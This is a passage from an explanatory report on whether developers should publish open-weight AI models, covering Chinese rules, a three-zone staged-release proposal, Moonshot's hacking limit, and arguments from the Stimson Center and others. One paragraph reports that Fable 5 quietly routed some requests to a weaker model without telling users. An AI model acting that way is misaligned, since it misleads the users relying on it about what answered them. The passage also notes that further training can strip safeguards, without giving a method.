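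**China.** China's 2023 rules on generative AI also cover both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that the rules mainly concern content, intellectual property and users' rights. Graham Webster of Stanford told journalists that Chinese rules address political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse. President Xi Jinping has endorsed open weights while calling for "human control" of AI. China's national cybersecurity standards committee has asked developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, specify prohibited uses and tell users about the risks of what they download.

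In November 2026, Tse and colleagues, including Z.ai staff, published a more detailed proposal that sorts models into three zones. Under the proposal, developers may fully release the weights of green-zone models. They should restrict or stage the release of yellow-zone models, for example by giving vetted researchers access first. They should suspend the release of red-zone models, which cross a set limit in a field like hacking or biology.

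The proposal judges a model by what a well-resourced attacker could turn it into, since its safeguards may not last. It sets a stricter limit on dangerous abilities for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because a host can still monitor and ban users. The limit depends on society as well as on the model. For example, a hacking ability might be acceptable once most organisations install patches within days, but not while they take months.

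Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, so Z.ai was partly assessing its own conduct. The proposal itself says that the remaining risk of an open-weight model depends largely on whether its safety training survives further training. GLM-5.3's did not, so limiting access to vetted partners for two weeks could postpone the risk but not remove it. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, so the delay was long enough for a prompt maintainer to fix one such flaw but far too short to clear a backlog of thousands.

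### Moonshot's limit on itself

Moonshot adopted a different rule for Kimi K3.1 Pro, that releasing its weights should not extend the frontier of hacking ability. Moonshot removed security material from the later stages of training, and the released model then scored slightly below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash on Moonshot's own exploit test. Anyone could already download the DeepSeek model.

Moonshot followed this rule about marginal risk even though doing so slightly reduced performance in a field that matters to some of its customers, and few other developers of open-weight models have done as much.

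The rule has two weaknesses. First, it lets the least cautious developer set the limit for everybody else, because each time somebody publishes a stronger model, Moonshot may release one just as strong. Second, a model can stay behind its rivals on the skill its developer measures and still move ahead on another. Moonshot's test covered writing exploits for known flaws, while AISI's tests covered long attacks on whole networks, where the released Kimi performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5.

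A rule shared by several developers would work better, since none of them would lose customers to the others by following it. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, even when each release looks acceptable compared with the last.

### Should developers keep publishing weights?

People who want to limit the release of dangerous weights start from the fact that a developer can publish withheld weights later but can't take back published ones. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, objects that every developer decides alone what is safe. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss to test what it could do after malicious training, but DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. The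 paper proposes stricter conditions for more capable models, with some weights available only to verified users for approved purposes.

Anthropic wants such conditions to be legally binding. In June it proposed letting the US government block any frontier model that fails independent safety tests, with fines linked to a company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, so limits on open weights would also hurt its competitors.

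David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House, replied after the launch of Kimi K3 that such controls would make the United States lose its lead. "The rest of the world won't play by our rules", he wrote. He is right that an American rule can't stop a Chinese release, but that is a stronger reason to seek an agreement with China than to oppose testing models. The proposal written with Z.ai suggests that at least one major Chinese developer accepts that some weights should stay private.

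Defenders of open weights worry about who gains power when access is restricted. The Stimson Center, a US foreign-policy institute, argues that limits on access let a few companies and officials decide who may use the best models and what those models may answer. Its first example is from June, when Fable 5 passed some requests about distillation to a weaker model without telling the user, until researchers protested and Anthropic made the switch visible. Its second is the recall of Fable 5 a few days later. Because the recall followed Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the Stimson Center also worries that officials could use safety powers to punish companies they dislike.

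Countries without their own frontier developers have more at stake. Gomes cites a study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors AI needs. For many governments, an open-weight model is the only advanced AI they can adapt and control themselves. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai makes a similar case for small security teams and maintainers of open-source software, who it argues should also have advanced defensive tools without depending on a few closed developers. Glasswing's patch figures give this some support, as the maintainers with the least help are the ones falling behind.

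Gomes also argues that restrictions push people towards unsupervised suppliers. His evidence includes smugglers who moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia processors, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools. These cases show that people evade restrictions, but not that evasion cancels the benefit, because a rule can still stop those who lack the money or patience to get around it. Gomes admits that the weights that give a country independence also let users remove the safeguards. He proposes that AI processors record or limit what people run on them, but this would not affect processors already in use.

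The third position is that dangerous abilities will spread, so effort should go into making them less harmful. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a safety research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has moved toward this position. It now treats society's resilience as a separate field because growing misuse has shown that prevention isn't enough. Its priorities include faster patching, shared reports of AI-assisted attacks, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

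Such defences work against every attacker, whichever model they use, and remain useful when new open-weight models appear, but they are slow and expensive. The Stimson Center, which also favours this approach, notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. In August, a new fund offered open-source projects free use of AI models for security work, but The Next Web (2026) noted that projects still need people to run the models and deal with what they find. The EU has done more to add duties than to provide staff. Since September 11, organisations that support open-source projects have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, though they face no fines if they don't.

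Better defences are also harder to build against biological attacks than against hacking. A software company can patch millions of machines in a day, but there is no comparably fast way to protect people exposed to a new pathogen. Screening DNA orders can stop an attacker from getting the material, provided suppliers in every country do it. The case for withholding weights is therefore stronger in biology than in hacking, where open-weight models already have much of the relevant ability and defenders can use it too.

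Despite their different slogans, the three camps agree on some points. The Stimson Center concedes that temporary restriction may have been the right choice for Mythos. Özcan and colleagues want stronger public defences, and want developers to release weights when there is good evidence that they can manage the risks. Tse and colleagues, writing with a company that publishes its weights, accept that developers should suspend some releases. Testing an open-weight model after deliberately training it for harm also has wide support, because this can be done before anyone downloads the model.

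Supporters and opponents of restriction still disagree about how to use the time it provides. Supporters can argue that maintainers need longer because they have patched only 12% of reported flaws. Opponents can answer that seven months of restricted access didn't bring in the programmers that maintainers lack, and that another seven won't either unless someone pays those programmers.
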